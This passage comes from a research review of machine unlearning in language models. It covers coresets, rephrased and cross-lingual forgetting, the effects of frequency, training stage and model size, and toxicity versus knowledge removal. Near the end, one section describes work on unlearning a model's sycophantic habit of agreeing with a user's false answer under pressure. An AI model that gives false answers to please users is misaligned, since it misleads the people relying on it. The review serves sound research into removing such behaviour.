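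- Check whether the model now prefers one label on every question. A model that always answers "yes" may still give "yes" a higher probability when it is correct.

### How many examples does unlearning need?

Within a single subject, a few examples can be enough for unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* compared full forget sets with small random samples of them. A coreset is a small part of a data set that gives similar results to the whole. The table shows results for RMU on Zephyr 7B, an open language model, using the hazardous biology material from WMDP. Random guessing would score 25% on the biology questions.

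| Share of the forget set used | Accuracy on hazardous biology | Accuracy on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 58.5% |
| 5% | 28.0% | 56.7% |
| 10% | 27.6% | 56.7% |
| 100% | 30.5% | 57.5% |

Even 1% of the set was enough for RMU, while NPO needed about 5%. The researchers found the same effect with computer security, news articles and the Harry Potter books. Three selection methods more elaborate than random sampling did no better, allowing for the variation between random samples.

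The smaller samples needed more epochs, and with 1% of the forget set, RMU took over 70 to match what it normally achieves in one. But 70 passes through 1% of the data involve about as many updates as 0.7 of a pass through all of it. The total amount of training may therefore matter more than the number of different examples. This may also explain why BoolQ resisted random-label training with the smaller set.

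To find out why so little text was enough, the researchers had a language model pick out the words in each sample that were most relevant to biosecurity. Unlearning only those words, for 300 epochs, produced most of the effect. The researchers suspect that the examples in these forget sets overlap heavily, and that the effect would be much weaker if the examples were independent. If so, unlearning 5% of a list of unrelated facts would probably not be enough to remove the rest. Forgetting is more likely to spread between facts on the same topic, since the models in the UPCORE experiments also forgot questions that Patil and colleagues had left out.

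### Other ways of asking about the same fact

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* describes unlearning as an asymmetric generalisation problem. The model has to forget a short list of facts, however a question about them is worded, and keep everything else it knows, which is too much to list. Unlearning therefore has to generalise widely to new wordings of the same facts but hardly at all to other facts.

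The researchers tested this with 25 facts about the Challenger disaster, using three types of question. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. A reverse question asks which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. An indirect question leaves out the name and asks how far into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred. Each question had 15 versions, and a fact counted as forgotten only if the model answered none of them correctly.

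The table gives the percentage of facts that Llama 3.2 3B still got right after unlearning with direct questions only. The last column shows the model's accuracy on other facts about the same shuttle that unlearning was supposed to preserve, such as the year of the first flight.

| Method | Direct questions | Direct or indirect | Reverse questions | Other facts about the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
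| Before unlearning | 92% | 92% | 100% | 44% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 12% | 8% | 0% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% | 16% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 0% |

After RMU, the model still revealed most of the facts when a question left out the shuttle's name, but it could no longer answer harmless questions about the shuttle. RMU's effect appeared whenever a question contained "Challenger" with a capital letter, but not when the word was in lower case. The model seems to have learned to react to the name instead of forgetting the facts.

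A better choice of training questions helped most methods. The researchers added reverse questions to the forget set. They also expanded the retain set with other facts about the shuttle, questions with similar wording and unrelated questions containing the word "Challenger". Under NPO, the share of facts that any question could draw out fell from 96% to 12%. Part of this drop is unsurprising because the training data now included reverse questions. But it still included no indirect questions, and the share that direct or indirect questions could draw out also fell, from 28% to 12%.

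The new data also made gradient difference much less damaging. Average accuracy on material to be kept was 51.1% before unlearning. It fell to 23.8% after unlearning with the old training data, but only to 45.2% with the new. For NPO, accuracy on this material was 40.8% with the old data and 39.8% with the new. The new data did not improve forgetting with RMU, since each fact could still be drawn out by at least one question.

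The paper's own method, JensUn++, came closest to forgetting only the targeted facts. It trains the model to switch to a refusal even after it has begun the right answer, and to keep its original output probabilities on retained questions. After the researchers removed four topics in turn from Llama 3.2 3B, the share of targeted facts that any question could draw out fell from 95% to 3%, while accuracy on retained material fell only from 53.2% to 51.6%. Questions in French or Spanish and attempts to trick the model drew out at most two percentage points more of the targeted facts. Each topic had only 25 target facts and a carefully built set of related questions, so a broad subject could be harder to remove.

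Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tested 13 unlearning methods on rephrased questions, other names for the same person, reversed relations and questions that require an extra step. For example, a model that has forgotten who Prince Charles's son is should also be unable to give the son's birthday. They conclude that existing methods usually remove only the exact wording used for training.

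Some of their results suggest that the methods had not removed even the answers to the original questions. After gradient ascent on 5% of the TOFU authors, Llama 2 still gave the right answers an average probability of 83% on the original questions and 60% on rephrased ones, compared with 15% and 12% for a model that had never learned about those authors. The researchers had adjusted the learning rates to keep general performance similar across methods, which may have made the unlearning too weak. We can only tell whether forgetting carries over to new wordings if the model has first forgotten the answers to the original questions.

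### Text derived from the forget set

A developer who removes a novel may also expect the model to get worse at fan fiction based on it. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 12 fantasy novels and their fan fiction, then used NPO to unlearn one of the novels. They scored the fan fiction with Min-k%, a test for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. Fan fiction sentences tended to look less forgotten the further their internal representations were from those of the novel.

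This is weak evidence that unlearning failed, because the model had trained on the fan fiction itself and the forget set did not include it. A test for training data should therefore still detect the fan fiction. The experiment does show that unlearning a book need not remove text based on it.

Jia and colleagues then built artificial test sets, which they call surrogates, to look for such gaps systematically. They fine-tuned the original model on the forget set and repeatedly rephrased forget-set sentences, choosing changes that moved each sentence's representation away from that of the original. They kept a rephrased sentence only if fine-tuning on the forget set had made it more probable, it was still fluent, and its representation was far enough from those in the forget set.

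One study tested two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU, on three language models, using toxic comments, hazardous biology and a novel as the material to be forgotten. It applied seven measures of unlearning. In 61.1% of cases, the average score on surrogates for the forget set differed from the score on the forget set itself by more than half a standard deviation. The surrogates mostly appeared less forgotten than the forget set.

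The procedure searches for difficult sentences, so the 61.1% is not an estimate of how often forgetting misses related text in general. Fine-tuning on a novel can also make a sentence more probable because it resembles the novel's style, even if it contains nothing specific to the book. Whether the model should forget such a sentence depends on why the developer wants the book removed.

### Forgetting across languages

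Translation allows a stricter test because it changes the wording completely but keeps the facts the same. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU into four languages. They taught Qwen 2.5 7B about the invented authors in one language, then used a second language to make it refuse questions about two of those authors. They scored whether its answers matched the meaning of the correct ones. The table shows how many points the score changed on questions asked in the language the model had learned the facts in.

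| Language of learning (score before unlearning) | Unlearned in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (93) | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese (82) | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German (90) | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian (95) | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish (99) | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Forgetting was nearly complete in the language used for unlearning and usually slight in the others. It was also asymmetric, as unlearning in English lowered the Turkish score by 55 points but unlearning in Turkish lowered the English score by only 16.

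Xiang and colleagues conclude that forgetting transfers best between languages that share a script and a language family, and that unlearning in a language with more pretraining data affects other languages more. English fits the claim about pretraining data, but Chinese does not, since unlearning in Chinese had little effect on other languages. The claim about script and family is also uncertain, because unlearning in English affected Turkish at least as much as German, although only German is in the same family as English. A shared script may matter more than a shared family, but five languages are too few to separate these influences.

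One measurement made before unlearning predicted some of the variation. A model that had learned the facts in English scored only 11 on German questions when it answered in German, but 61 points more when the researchers told it to answer in English. It could evidently retrieve the facts from a German question but not express them in German. Across the 20 language pairs, this gain correlated at 0.50 with how far forgetting carried over. With so few pairs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.77.

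Skow and colleagues covered many more languages with their 174 combinations of language and script. They call each pairing of a question language with an answer language a route, and measure how far unlearning closes it:

removal = (p after learning − p after unlearning) / (p after learning − p without learning)

Here p is the probability of the correct answer, and the last term comes from a model that never learned the facts. Fewer than 20% of the other routes closed as fully as the one used for unlearning.

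Unlearning removed 97–100% of the model's access to the facts in the original language, but it was often less thorough in others. The share of other languages that met the demanding standard of at least 90% removal was 18% for RMU, 30% for SimNPO and 71% for gradient difference. The facts were also much less accessible in other languages before unlearning. Learning them had raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.82 in the original language, but by only 0.09 when both the question and the answer were in another language. Even so, in the worst language, RMU left an average of 75% of the access that the model had gained.

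A model that has unlearned a fact in one script can still recall it in another, even within the same language. In one example, Skow and colleagues used Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet for unlearning. The probability of the right answer to a question about an author's genre fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 in that script, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in the usual Hindi script.

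Training on every language would leave fewer ways to reach the forgotten information, but in their experiments it also did more damage to retained facts and to the model's writing in other languages. They therefore looked for the best three of six languages to train on. The best choice left 14–31% less access to the forgotten information in the remaining languages than the average choice.

Their selection method, COVER, uses the model's hidden states to measure how much more similar a harmless text is to its translation than to the closest unrelated text in the other language. The simplest version picks three languages so that each remaining language has a close match among them. A version trained on earlier unlearning results picked the same languages for two of the three models. On two new forget sets, COVER reduced remaining access by 8–27% compared with the average choice. Similarity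 between hidden states therefore helps predict where forgetting will spread, which is consistent with the linear model of overlapping questions.

Choosing the three languages that worked best individually was less reliable than using COVER. In one comparison, Llama still produced the full answer in 32.4% of cases with the individually best languages and in 25.7% with COVER. Two languages that each work well may cover the same neighbours and leave others exposed.

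### Choosing what to put in the forget set

Benchmarks supply a forget set, but a real request may name only a song or book. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied how to turn such a request into training examples. The text of a well-known work can be scattered across the training data. The researchers found lyrics from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in a Python file, a news report about a flash mob and a restaurant review. A new song can also contain older text; one by The Weeknd quotes a poem from 1910.

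In one study, researchers tested whether models could stop reciting 50 works while keeping the ability to recite others and answer questions about their content. A passage counted as recitable if the model, given 100 characters, had at least a 0.1% chance of producing the next 100 exactly. The researchers built some forget sets by searching the training data for text that matched the 50 works. As a stress test, they built others from the works themselves, including the passages used for testing.

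The table gives averages for three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The search results come from pretraining data. UNDIAL trains a model on its own output probabilities after lowering those of the targeted words.

| Forget set | Method | Fall in recitable passages, requested works | Fall in recitable passages, other works | Change on general tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
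| Search results | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Search results | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| The works themselves | SimNPO | 100% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| The works themselves | UNDIAL | 100% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| The works themselves | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

The choice of examples made a very large difference under SimNPO and very little under UNDIAL. Poor results with SimNPO alone therefore don't show that the search failed to find the right text, since the same examples worked almost perfectly with another method. This is consistent with the finding that a random 5% of a forget set can replace the whole, because random samples of one collection resemble each other, whereas search results and the original works can be quite different texts.

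Jha and colleagues used forget sets of different sizes and trained on each for the same number of epochs, so larger sets also got more updates. Some of the advantage of using the works themselves could therefore come from the amount of training. Repeating the comparison with equal numbers of updates would show how much of it depends on the text.

No combination suppressed the requested works without also suppressing many others. Jha and colleagues suggest that different works share supporting text in the training data. The models may instead have lost some of their general tendency to continue a text word for word, much as random labels may disrupt a general way of choosing answers. Using UNDIAL on the works themselves lowered accuracy on questions about the content of songs and books by only 2.6 points, so the models retained much of the content they no longer reproduced word for word. Testing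 the models on memorised works that share no phrases with the requested ones would help distinguish the two explanations.

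## Do training frequency, training stage and model size matter?

Facts that appear often in a model's training data are harder to unlearn than rare ones, but this difference may only appear when the test differs from the questions used for unlearning. Facts from a model's original training also seem harder to remove than facts that researchers add later. The evidence on model size is mixed.

### Rare and frequent biographies

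Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach tested the effect of frequency in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*. They expected facts that appeared more often in training to be harder to unlearn, because the model would have a stronger "belief" in them. To control the training data, they trained small versions of GPT-2, with 20 to 210 million parameters, from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birthday, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work.

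About a sixth of the people formed the frequent group, whose biographies appeared ten times as often as everyone else's. Another sixth formed the rare group, half of all the people formed the retain set, and the rest were used to check for collateral damage. The models also trained on questions and answers, but only about people in the retain set, so they had to answer questions about anyone else from the biographies they had learned.

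The unlearning data contained only questions. Under gradient ascent, accuracy on questions fell at a similar rate for both groups, and the frequent group's 20-point advantage appeared only when the model completed biographies. SimNPO showed a similar pattern, and the frequent group was harder to unlearn at all four model sizes.

Some of the fall in question accuracy happened because the model had become worse at answering questions about anyone. For people who were not part of the unlearning, accuracy fell by about 25% on questions but only about 10% on biographies.

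Refusal training was the exception. Biography accuracy never fell below 98% for either group, so frequency could not make much difference. The researchers suggest that the models simply memorised "I don't know" as a response, because the phrase had not appeared in the original training.

The frequent biographies also came in more varied wordings than the rare ones, because the researchers drew new sentence templates each time they repeated a biography. The completion test used newly drawn templates too, which may favour facts that a model has already seen in many forms. Repeating the same wording ten times would show how much of the 20-point gap comes from repetition alone.

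### Capitals, authors and general facts

The second experiment used OLMo-7B, whose training data are public. The researchers collected questions about capital cities, book authors and general facts, then counted how often each subject and its answer appeared within 200 tokens of each other in the training data. They made the model unlearn either a high-frequency or a low-frequency group of questions and used a medium-frequency group as the retain set.

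| Type of fact | Median count, rare group | Median count, frequent group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| General facts | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Book authors | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |

When unlearning reduced general performance by a similar amount, OLMo usually kept more correct answers about facts that were frequent in its training data than about less frequent ones. Even where it lost its correct answers about the frequent facts, it kept at least 99% of its original performance on them in a true-or-false test.

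The main text reports this effect in every experiment, but the plot captions do not. For capitals and general facts, the captions report it in both tests under gradient ascent, SimNPO and refusal training. For book authors, they report it in only one test under gradient ascent and refusal training, and in neither under SimNPO. The ratio between the two groups was also smallest for book authors, which may explain the weaker effect.

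The counts are only a rough measure of exposure. *Othello* is in the rare group because the researchers searched for its full title, "The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice", which appears near Shakespeare's name only 128 times. Errors like this probably make the effect of frequency look smaller than it is.

A more serious problem is that the questions about frequent facts differ from those about rare ones. Some of the frequent general facts are about which continent a country is in, while the rare ones include the publisher of a particular video game. A model that had forgotten where Libya is could still guess Africa. The biographies avoid this problem because the researchers assigned the facts at random.

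A common answer can survive unlearning even when the fact itself is rare. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) taught image-and-text models about 60 invented people, then made them unlearn five of those people using a method that updates only the weights most closely linked to the target. On average, at least one type of question still revealed a person's gender in 100% of cases and nationality in 83%, but home address in 32% and identity number in 31%. Medication survived in 99% of cases, but 41 of the 60 people took none, so a model could often be right by guessing "none".

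Popularity had a less consistent effect in *ShadowBench* (2026), which used NPO to unlearn well-known and less well-known names from a newer model, Qwen3 8B. When asked about what it still associated with the names, the model scored 79% for well-known names and 60% for less well-known ones in sport, but 65% and 90% in technology, and 37% and 63% in entertainment. A second measure of leakage ranged from 74% to 92% for well-known names and was zero for less well-known ones. The two groups seem to leak information in different ways, so which looks harder to unlearn depends on the measure.

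### Why a model can recognise an answer it no longer gives

In OLMo's true-or-false test, the prompt contains ten solved examples followed by a question and its correct answer. The test compares the model's probabilities for "True" and "False", so the model only has to recognise the correct answer, not produce it.

Unlearning mainly affects whether the model produces the answer. Gradient ascent makes "Beijing" less likely after a question about China's capital, but it does not train the model to reject Beijing when the prompt already contains it. The remaining association may be strong enough for the model to recognise the correct answer but too weak to make that answer its most likely output.

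General damage to question answering widens the gap. After unlearning, OLMo got worse at answering unrelated questions, especially without worked examples in the prompt, but its scores on two multiple-choice tests that rely on probabilities did not fall. Some of the missing answers may therefore reflect a problem with answering questions, as in the biography experiment.

The true-or-false test only checks correct answers, so a model that always preferred "True" would score perfectly without knowing anything. One of the ten examples also wrongly marks "No" as a false answer to the question of whether sharks are mammals. Adding wrong answers to the test, such as Shanghai for China's capital, would show whether the model can still tell correct answers from wrong ones.

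### Text memorised word for word

Earlier research on how strongly models remember text focused on passages they can recite. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024), in *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, scored a passage by the share of its tokens that a model predicts correctly from the text before them. Researchers usually stopped unlearning when the average score fell to the level for unfamiliar text, about 33% for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo.

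They applied this rule to 32 easily extracted passages. When the average reached the threshold, five passages still scored above 60%, while eight had fallen below 10%. They also count very low scores as failures, because an attacker could exploit them.

The proposed alternative, selective gradient ascent, updates the model only on passages that are still above a chosen limit. In a test with 16 passages, ordinary gradient ascent left an average of 4.6 passages outside the 15% to 60% range, compared with 1.0 for the selective version. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 7.0 and 0.8. An average can therefore hide the most strongly memorised passages, which could also happen when a forget set mixes rare and frequent facts.

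### Does frequency act through confidence?

Repetition probably makes a model more confident, and according to the margin account, confident answers are harder to overturn. The biography experiment did not compare the groups' confidence, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

Accuracy fell at a similar rate for people who appeared often in the training data and people who appeared less often. This also does not fit the simplest version of the explanation, that the model is more confident in its answers about the first group and so takes longer to unlearn them. Frequency may instead limit how far unlearning spreads from questions to other text, perhaps because the model can recall a fact in more ways after seeing it in many contexts.

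*Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) compared examples that appeared once, 10 times or 100 times in training. For examples that appeared once, how well the model had memorised them was only weakly related to how hard they were to unlearn. The relation grew stronger with repetition. This suggests that frequency affects unlearning difficulty partly through how strongly the model memorises an example. However, memorisation may have varied too little among examples seen once to produce a strong correlation. Feng and colleagues also found that frequent examples were often harder to unlearn, as measured by their MRD score.

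How often a fact appears in training data does not always predict whether later training will erase it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model on the identifiers of Gene Ontology terms, a standard vocabulary for describing genes, and recorded which identifiers the model already knew but unintentionally lost. Neither a term's popularity in the training data nor a measure of the model's latent knowledge significantly predicted these losses, but including a term in the fine-tuning set made its loss 90% less likely.

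A better test would compare facts that a model is equally confident about but that appeared at different frequencies in its training data. If the more frequent facts were still harder to unlearn, frequency would have an effect separate from confidence. This experiment would be possible with OLMo because its training data is public.

### Facts from pre-training and facts from fine-tuning

Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pre-training, the first stage of training, on a huge collection of text. Unlearning experiments often add facts by fine-tuning and then try to remove them. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unlearning affects the two kinds of knowledge in the same way.

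One study compared unlearning facts about real people and landmarks with unlearning facts about invented ones, in two models that handle images and text. The models had learned the real examples in pre-training and the invented ones through fine-tuning. Under NPO with identical settings, performance on the fine-tuned facts collapsed within the first epoch, while performance on the pre-trained facts declined much more slowly. The gap was smaller when averaged across eight methods, some of which barely removed anything or broke the model entirely.

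Chew and colleagues suggest that unlearning can simply reverse a recent fine-tuning update, whereas pre-trained knowledge is entangled with other useful knowledge. They support this with a proof that, under certain assumptions, removing pre-trained knowledge must reduce performance on other material by at least

μγ² / (2K²) − ε₀γ / K

Here γ is how far the score on the target must fall, and K limits how much that score can change for a given change in the weights. The constant ε₀ limits how quickly performance on other material could initially improve, and μ sets how sharply that performance deteriorates as the weights move away from their original values. If K and μ are 1 and ε₀ is 0.1, lowering the target score by 0.5 reduces performance on other material by at least 0.075. Lowering the target score by 1 raises that minimum to 0.4, more than five times as much.

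A developer can remove fine-tuned facts from a model without harming what it knew before fine-tuning, by restoring its original weights. But this also erases everything else the model learned in fine-tuning. In TOFU, that includes the invented authors the model is supposed to remember, so this method doesn't work there.

The result for pre-trained facts depends heavily on the assumption about μ, which is that moving the weights will harm other knowledge. The proof therefore assumes most of what it is meant to show. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong and that their bound is not a universal guarantee.

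A more direct limitation of their experiment is that the real and invented examples probably differed in more than training stage. Famous people and landmarks appear often in pre-training data, so stage and frequency are hard to separate. The models may also have learned the invented examples less firmly. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* found that models fine-tuned on two existing benchmarks gave invented people's names much lower probabilities than a model gave the names of 20 public figures. The paper also identified layers that retrieved the public figures' names, but found no coherent pattern for the invented people.

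Chew and colleagues also fine-tuned their models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Facts learned by updating the whole model might be harder to remove.

Training stage may also affect which method works best. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) tested model editing, which changes selected weights to replace a stored fact. Editing seemed to work better on pre-trained knowledge, while basic unlearning methods seemed to work better on fine-tuned knowledge. In *GONE*, two editing methods also appeared to do better than gradient ascent and NPO at removing common-sense relations, which models learn in pre-training.

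More training on an example does not always make it harder to remove. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) studied grokking, in which a model begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. In language models, unlearning worked better on examples that showed signs of this change than on others. With forget sets of 50 to 100 examples, the improvement reached 40–50% for some methods. The researchers attribute this to better-organised representations, so how a model learned something may matter as well as how often it saw it.

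### Benchmarks built on invented facts

Qiu and colleagues list 14 unlearning benchmarks, nine of which fine-tune a model on the material before removing it. They count 31 studies that use TOFU and 17 that use WMDP, which targets knowledge from pre-training. If fine-tuned facts are easier to remove, much of this research may overestimate how well unlearning would work on real personal data or hazardous knowledge.

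Invented facts are still useful for controlled experiments, partly because researchers can train a comparison model without the forget set using little compute. But success in unlearning them is weak evidence that a method will remove something the model learned in pre-training.

The ranking of unlearning methods may also differ between invented and real subjects. MANU, which removes selected neurons, outperformed gradient difference on an earlier benchmark of invented people, but gradient difference did better when Chew and colleagues tested both on real people and objects. They also tuned each method separately, which was not done for the earlier benchmark, so the kind of knowledge may not be the only reason the ranking changed.

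One alternative is to use real but obscure facts. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) chose topics such as the Battle of Talas and the Cod Wars, which models know from pre-training but which have fewer connections to other knowledge than Harry Potter does. Such facts are relatively rare, so they could still be easier to remove than famous ones. *PULSE* (2025) instead tests fine-tuned and pre-trained knowledge separately, to show whether a method works on only one of them.

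### Larger models

In the biography experiment, larger models stopped answering the targeted questions but kept more of the corresponding biographies. The gap between the two tests widened as models grew from 20 to 210 million parameters. A developer who tested only the questions would therefore be more likely to overestimate forgetting in larger models.

Larger models can also keep more of their other abilities after unlearning. When Bărbulescu and Triantafillou used gradient ascent to remove 16 passages from GPT-Neo models, the smallest model's score on a measure of dialogue quality fell from 10.3 to 2.3, while the largest model's score fell only from 11.2 to 11.0. The smallest had 125 million parameters and the largest had 2.7 billion.

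Tests on models with billions of parameters give conflicting results. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* compared two sizes of LLaVA 1.5, a model that handles images and text, on questions about invented people. The table shows the percentage of answers that still contained the correct personal details after unlearning.

| Method | People to forget, 7B | People to forget, 13B | People to keep, 7B | People to keep, 13B |
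|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 27% | 40% | 57% | 68% |
| Gradient difference | 29% | 41% | 75% | 78% |
| NPO | 22% | 36% | 50% | 63% |

The researchers conclude that the larger model stores information more redundantly, which makes the information harder to erase. But the larger model also kept more of what it was supposed to remember. Under gradient ascent and NPO, the gap between the two groups of people was almost the same at both sizes, so the same training settings may have changed the larger model less. Under gradient difference, the gap shrank from 46 points in the smaller model to 37 in the larger one, which is better evidence that selective unlearning was harder in the larger model.

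Sun and colleagues found the opposite with gradient ascent on the same two sizes of LLaVA. The smaller model still answered 98% of direct questions about the people it was meant to forget, while the larger one answered only 55%. The larger model's accuracy on the people it was meant to remember also fell, to 66%. In the Qwen3-VL family, one method left 40% of the targeted details accessible at two billion parameters, 45% at four billion and 14% at eight billion. The eight-billion-parameter model also lost the most knowledge it was meant to keep. Comparing sizes fairly would require tuning each model to retain the same level of this knowledge before measuring how much it had forgotten.

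*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) reports more favourable results for larger models. After Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes were fine-tuned on TOFU, the larger ones had memorised more. According to the fitted curves, a tenfold increase in parameters multiplied the score for reproducing answers by about 1.9 on the original questions and about 1.3 on rephrased ones. After unlearning, scores on the forget set were similar at all sizes, and larger models kept more of their other knowledge.

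The paper's own method trains each model until the forgotten tokens no longer score much higher than their closest alternatives. This stopping rule could itself make forgetting similar across model sizes, but SimNPO, which has no such rule, gave similar results. The tests also used only questions, so the result is compatible with the biography experiment, in which larger models kept more knowledge that questions did not reveal.

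These comparisons cover models of up to about 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest in use, partly because unlearning in larger models takes more memory. With eight high-end graphics processors, *UCD* (2025) could run existing unlearning methods on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, but NPO ran out of memory on the 70-billion-parameter version.

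## Are behaviours such as toxicity easier to remove than knowledge?

Behaviours are not consistently easier to remove than knowledge. When researchers limited the damage to the rest of the model, some methods worked better on an abusive tendency and others on knowledge of hazardous biology. Behaviours recently learned in fine-tuning are often easy to reverse, even when they affect the model's answers on many subjects, so broad targets do not always resist unlearning.

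### Losing a tendency but keeping the ability

A fact answers a limited set of questions, whereas a behaviour such as toxicity can appear in response to almost any prompt. The developer wants the model to behave this way less often, but may want it to keep the related knowledge and skills. A model that moderates online comments, for instance, has to recognise insults without producing them. (ToxiGen tests only recognition, so its resistance to random-label forgetting doesn't show whether toxic output is hard to remove.)

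*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) gives an example in which unlearning must preserve the knowledge. A model has learned that Concorde was assembled in Filton, but agrees with a user's wrong answer when instructed to please the user. Unlearning has to break the link between the instruction and the false answer, and making one particular sentence less likely will not do that.

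Researchers trained two 32-billion-parameter models to give the same answers under pressure as they gave without it. This could remove almost all of the false answers, but it also taught the models to ignore harmless instructions. An improved version adds a short acknowledgement of the pressure to the training examples and uses harmless instructions as a retain set. It cut the rate of false answers from 50–67% to 1.0–2.5% without this side effect. Removing a behaviour can therefore damage the model's other responses to the same context, and tests of general knowledge would miss this damage.

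A model can also lose a tendency while keeping the internal features that produce it. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) cites research in which training on preferred and rejected answers made a model less toxic. The directions in the network that promote toxic text remained largely intact, but small changes elsewhere kept the model from activating them.

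### Separate objectives for toxicity and knowledge

Atil and colleagues argue that each kind of target needs its own unlearning objective. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Olmo 3 7B on the hazardous knowledge in WMDP and on prompts that tend to provoke toxic text.

Their objective for removing knowledge is a variant of RMU that depends only on the direction of the hidden states, not their length. It also adjusts the weight on the retain loss during training instead of fixing it in advance.

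For toxicity, they first trained linear probes to recognise toxic text in nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the network. Each probe gives a toxicity direction d for its layer. The forget loss is

Σ (hᵢ · dᵢ)²

where hᵢ is the hidden state in layer i at the last token of a toxic text. The loss is zero when every hidden state is at right angles to its layer's toxicity direction. The retain loss is the same as for knowledge.

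To compare methods, Atil and colleagues multiply a forgetting score by a utility score. The tests of general and hazardous knowledge have four options, so guessing gives 25%:

utility = (general accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

forgetting of knowledge = 1 − (hazardous accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

forgetting of toxicity = 1 − toxicity

They do not write out the second formula, but it is the natural reading of their description. Suppose a model has 40% accuracy on hazardous questions and 55% on general ones after unlearning. Its forgetting score is 0.80 and its utility is 0.40, so the combined score is 0.32. A model that starts with 62.5% accuracy on both kinds of question has a combined score of 0.25 before any unlearning. Perfect unlearning could raise that to at most 0.50, unless its general accuracy improved.

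| Target | Model | No unlearning | RMU | Adaptive RMU | New objective for this target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Llama | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Knowledge | Mistral | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Knowledge | Qwen | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Knowledge | Olmo | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Toxicity | Llama | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Toxicity | Mistral | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
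| Toxicity | Qwen | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Toxicity | Olmo | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

The toxicity objective had the highest score on all four models, and the knowledge objective on three. On Llama, the knowledge objective scored 0.00, which probably means general accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

These results do not suggest that toxicity is easier to remove. With the best method for each model, the knowledge score improved by 0.03 to 0.15 and the toxicity score by 0.02 to 0.09. Only on Llama did the toxicity score improve more than the knowledge score. However, the two scales are not equivalent, because one measures accuracy above chance and the other measures the toxicity of the output. Several of the gains are small, and the table gives no error ranges.

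Atil and colleagues found that the knowledge objective reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, compared with 6–24% for the objective they designed for toxicity. They attribute this gap to differences in how models represent knowledge and toxicity. Earlier research suggests that models store facts in fairly stable locations, whereas toxicity seems to be spread across layers. In Llama, the toxicity directions for most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

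Much of the difference may come from the number of layers each objective is applied to. RMU normally works on the hidden states of one layer, and the toxicity objective also did little when Atil and colleagues applied it to only one or two. They don't report testing the toxicity objective on knowledge, so it's unclear whether each objective suits only its own target. Their measurement may also favour the toxicity objective, because the probes and the classifier that scored the models' output both come from the same dataset of toxic text.

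### Comparing targets at equal damage

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) allows a more direct comparison because it used the same limit on collateral damage for every method. Training stopped once the model's predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text differed from the original model's by a fixed amount. The targets included hazardous biology and a tendency to give abusive advice about animals. For the abusive advice, each example in the retain set was a harmless version of one in the forget set, with changes such as replacing "torture" with "nurture".

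The table shows the average per-token probability that the models assigned to the unwanted answers immediately after unlearning. RepSelect, the paper's own method, weakens the parts of each update that the forget set is most likely to share with ordinary text.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, biology | Llama 3.1 8B, abusive advice | Qwen 3.5 9B, biology | Qwen 3.5 9B, abusive advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
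| No unlearning | 0.160 | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.128 |
| Gradient difference | 0.144 | 0.154 | 0.055 | 0.099 |
| NPO | 0.136 | 0.124 | 0.060 | 0.121 |
| SimNPO | 0.160 | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.126 |
| RMU | 0.159 | 0.135 | 0.067 | 0.034 |
| UNDIAL | 0.140 | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| RepSelect | 0.017 | 0.128 | 0.023 | 0.090 |

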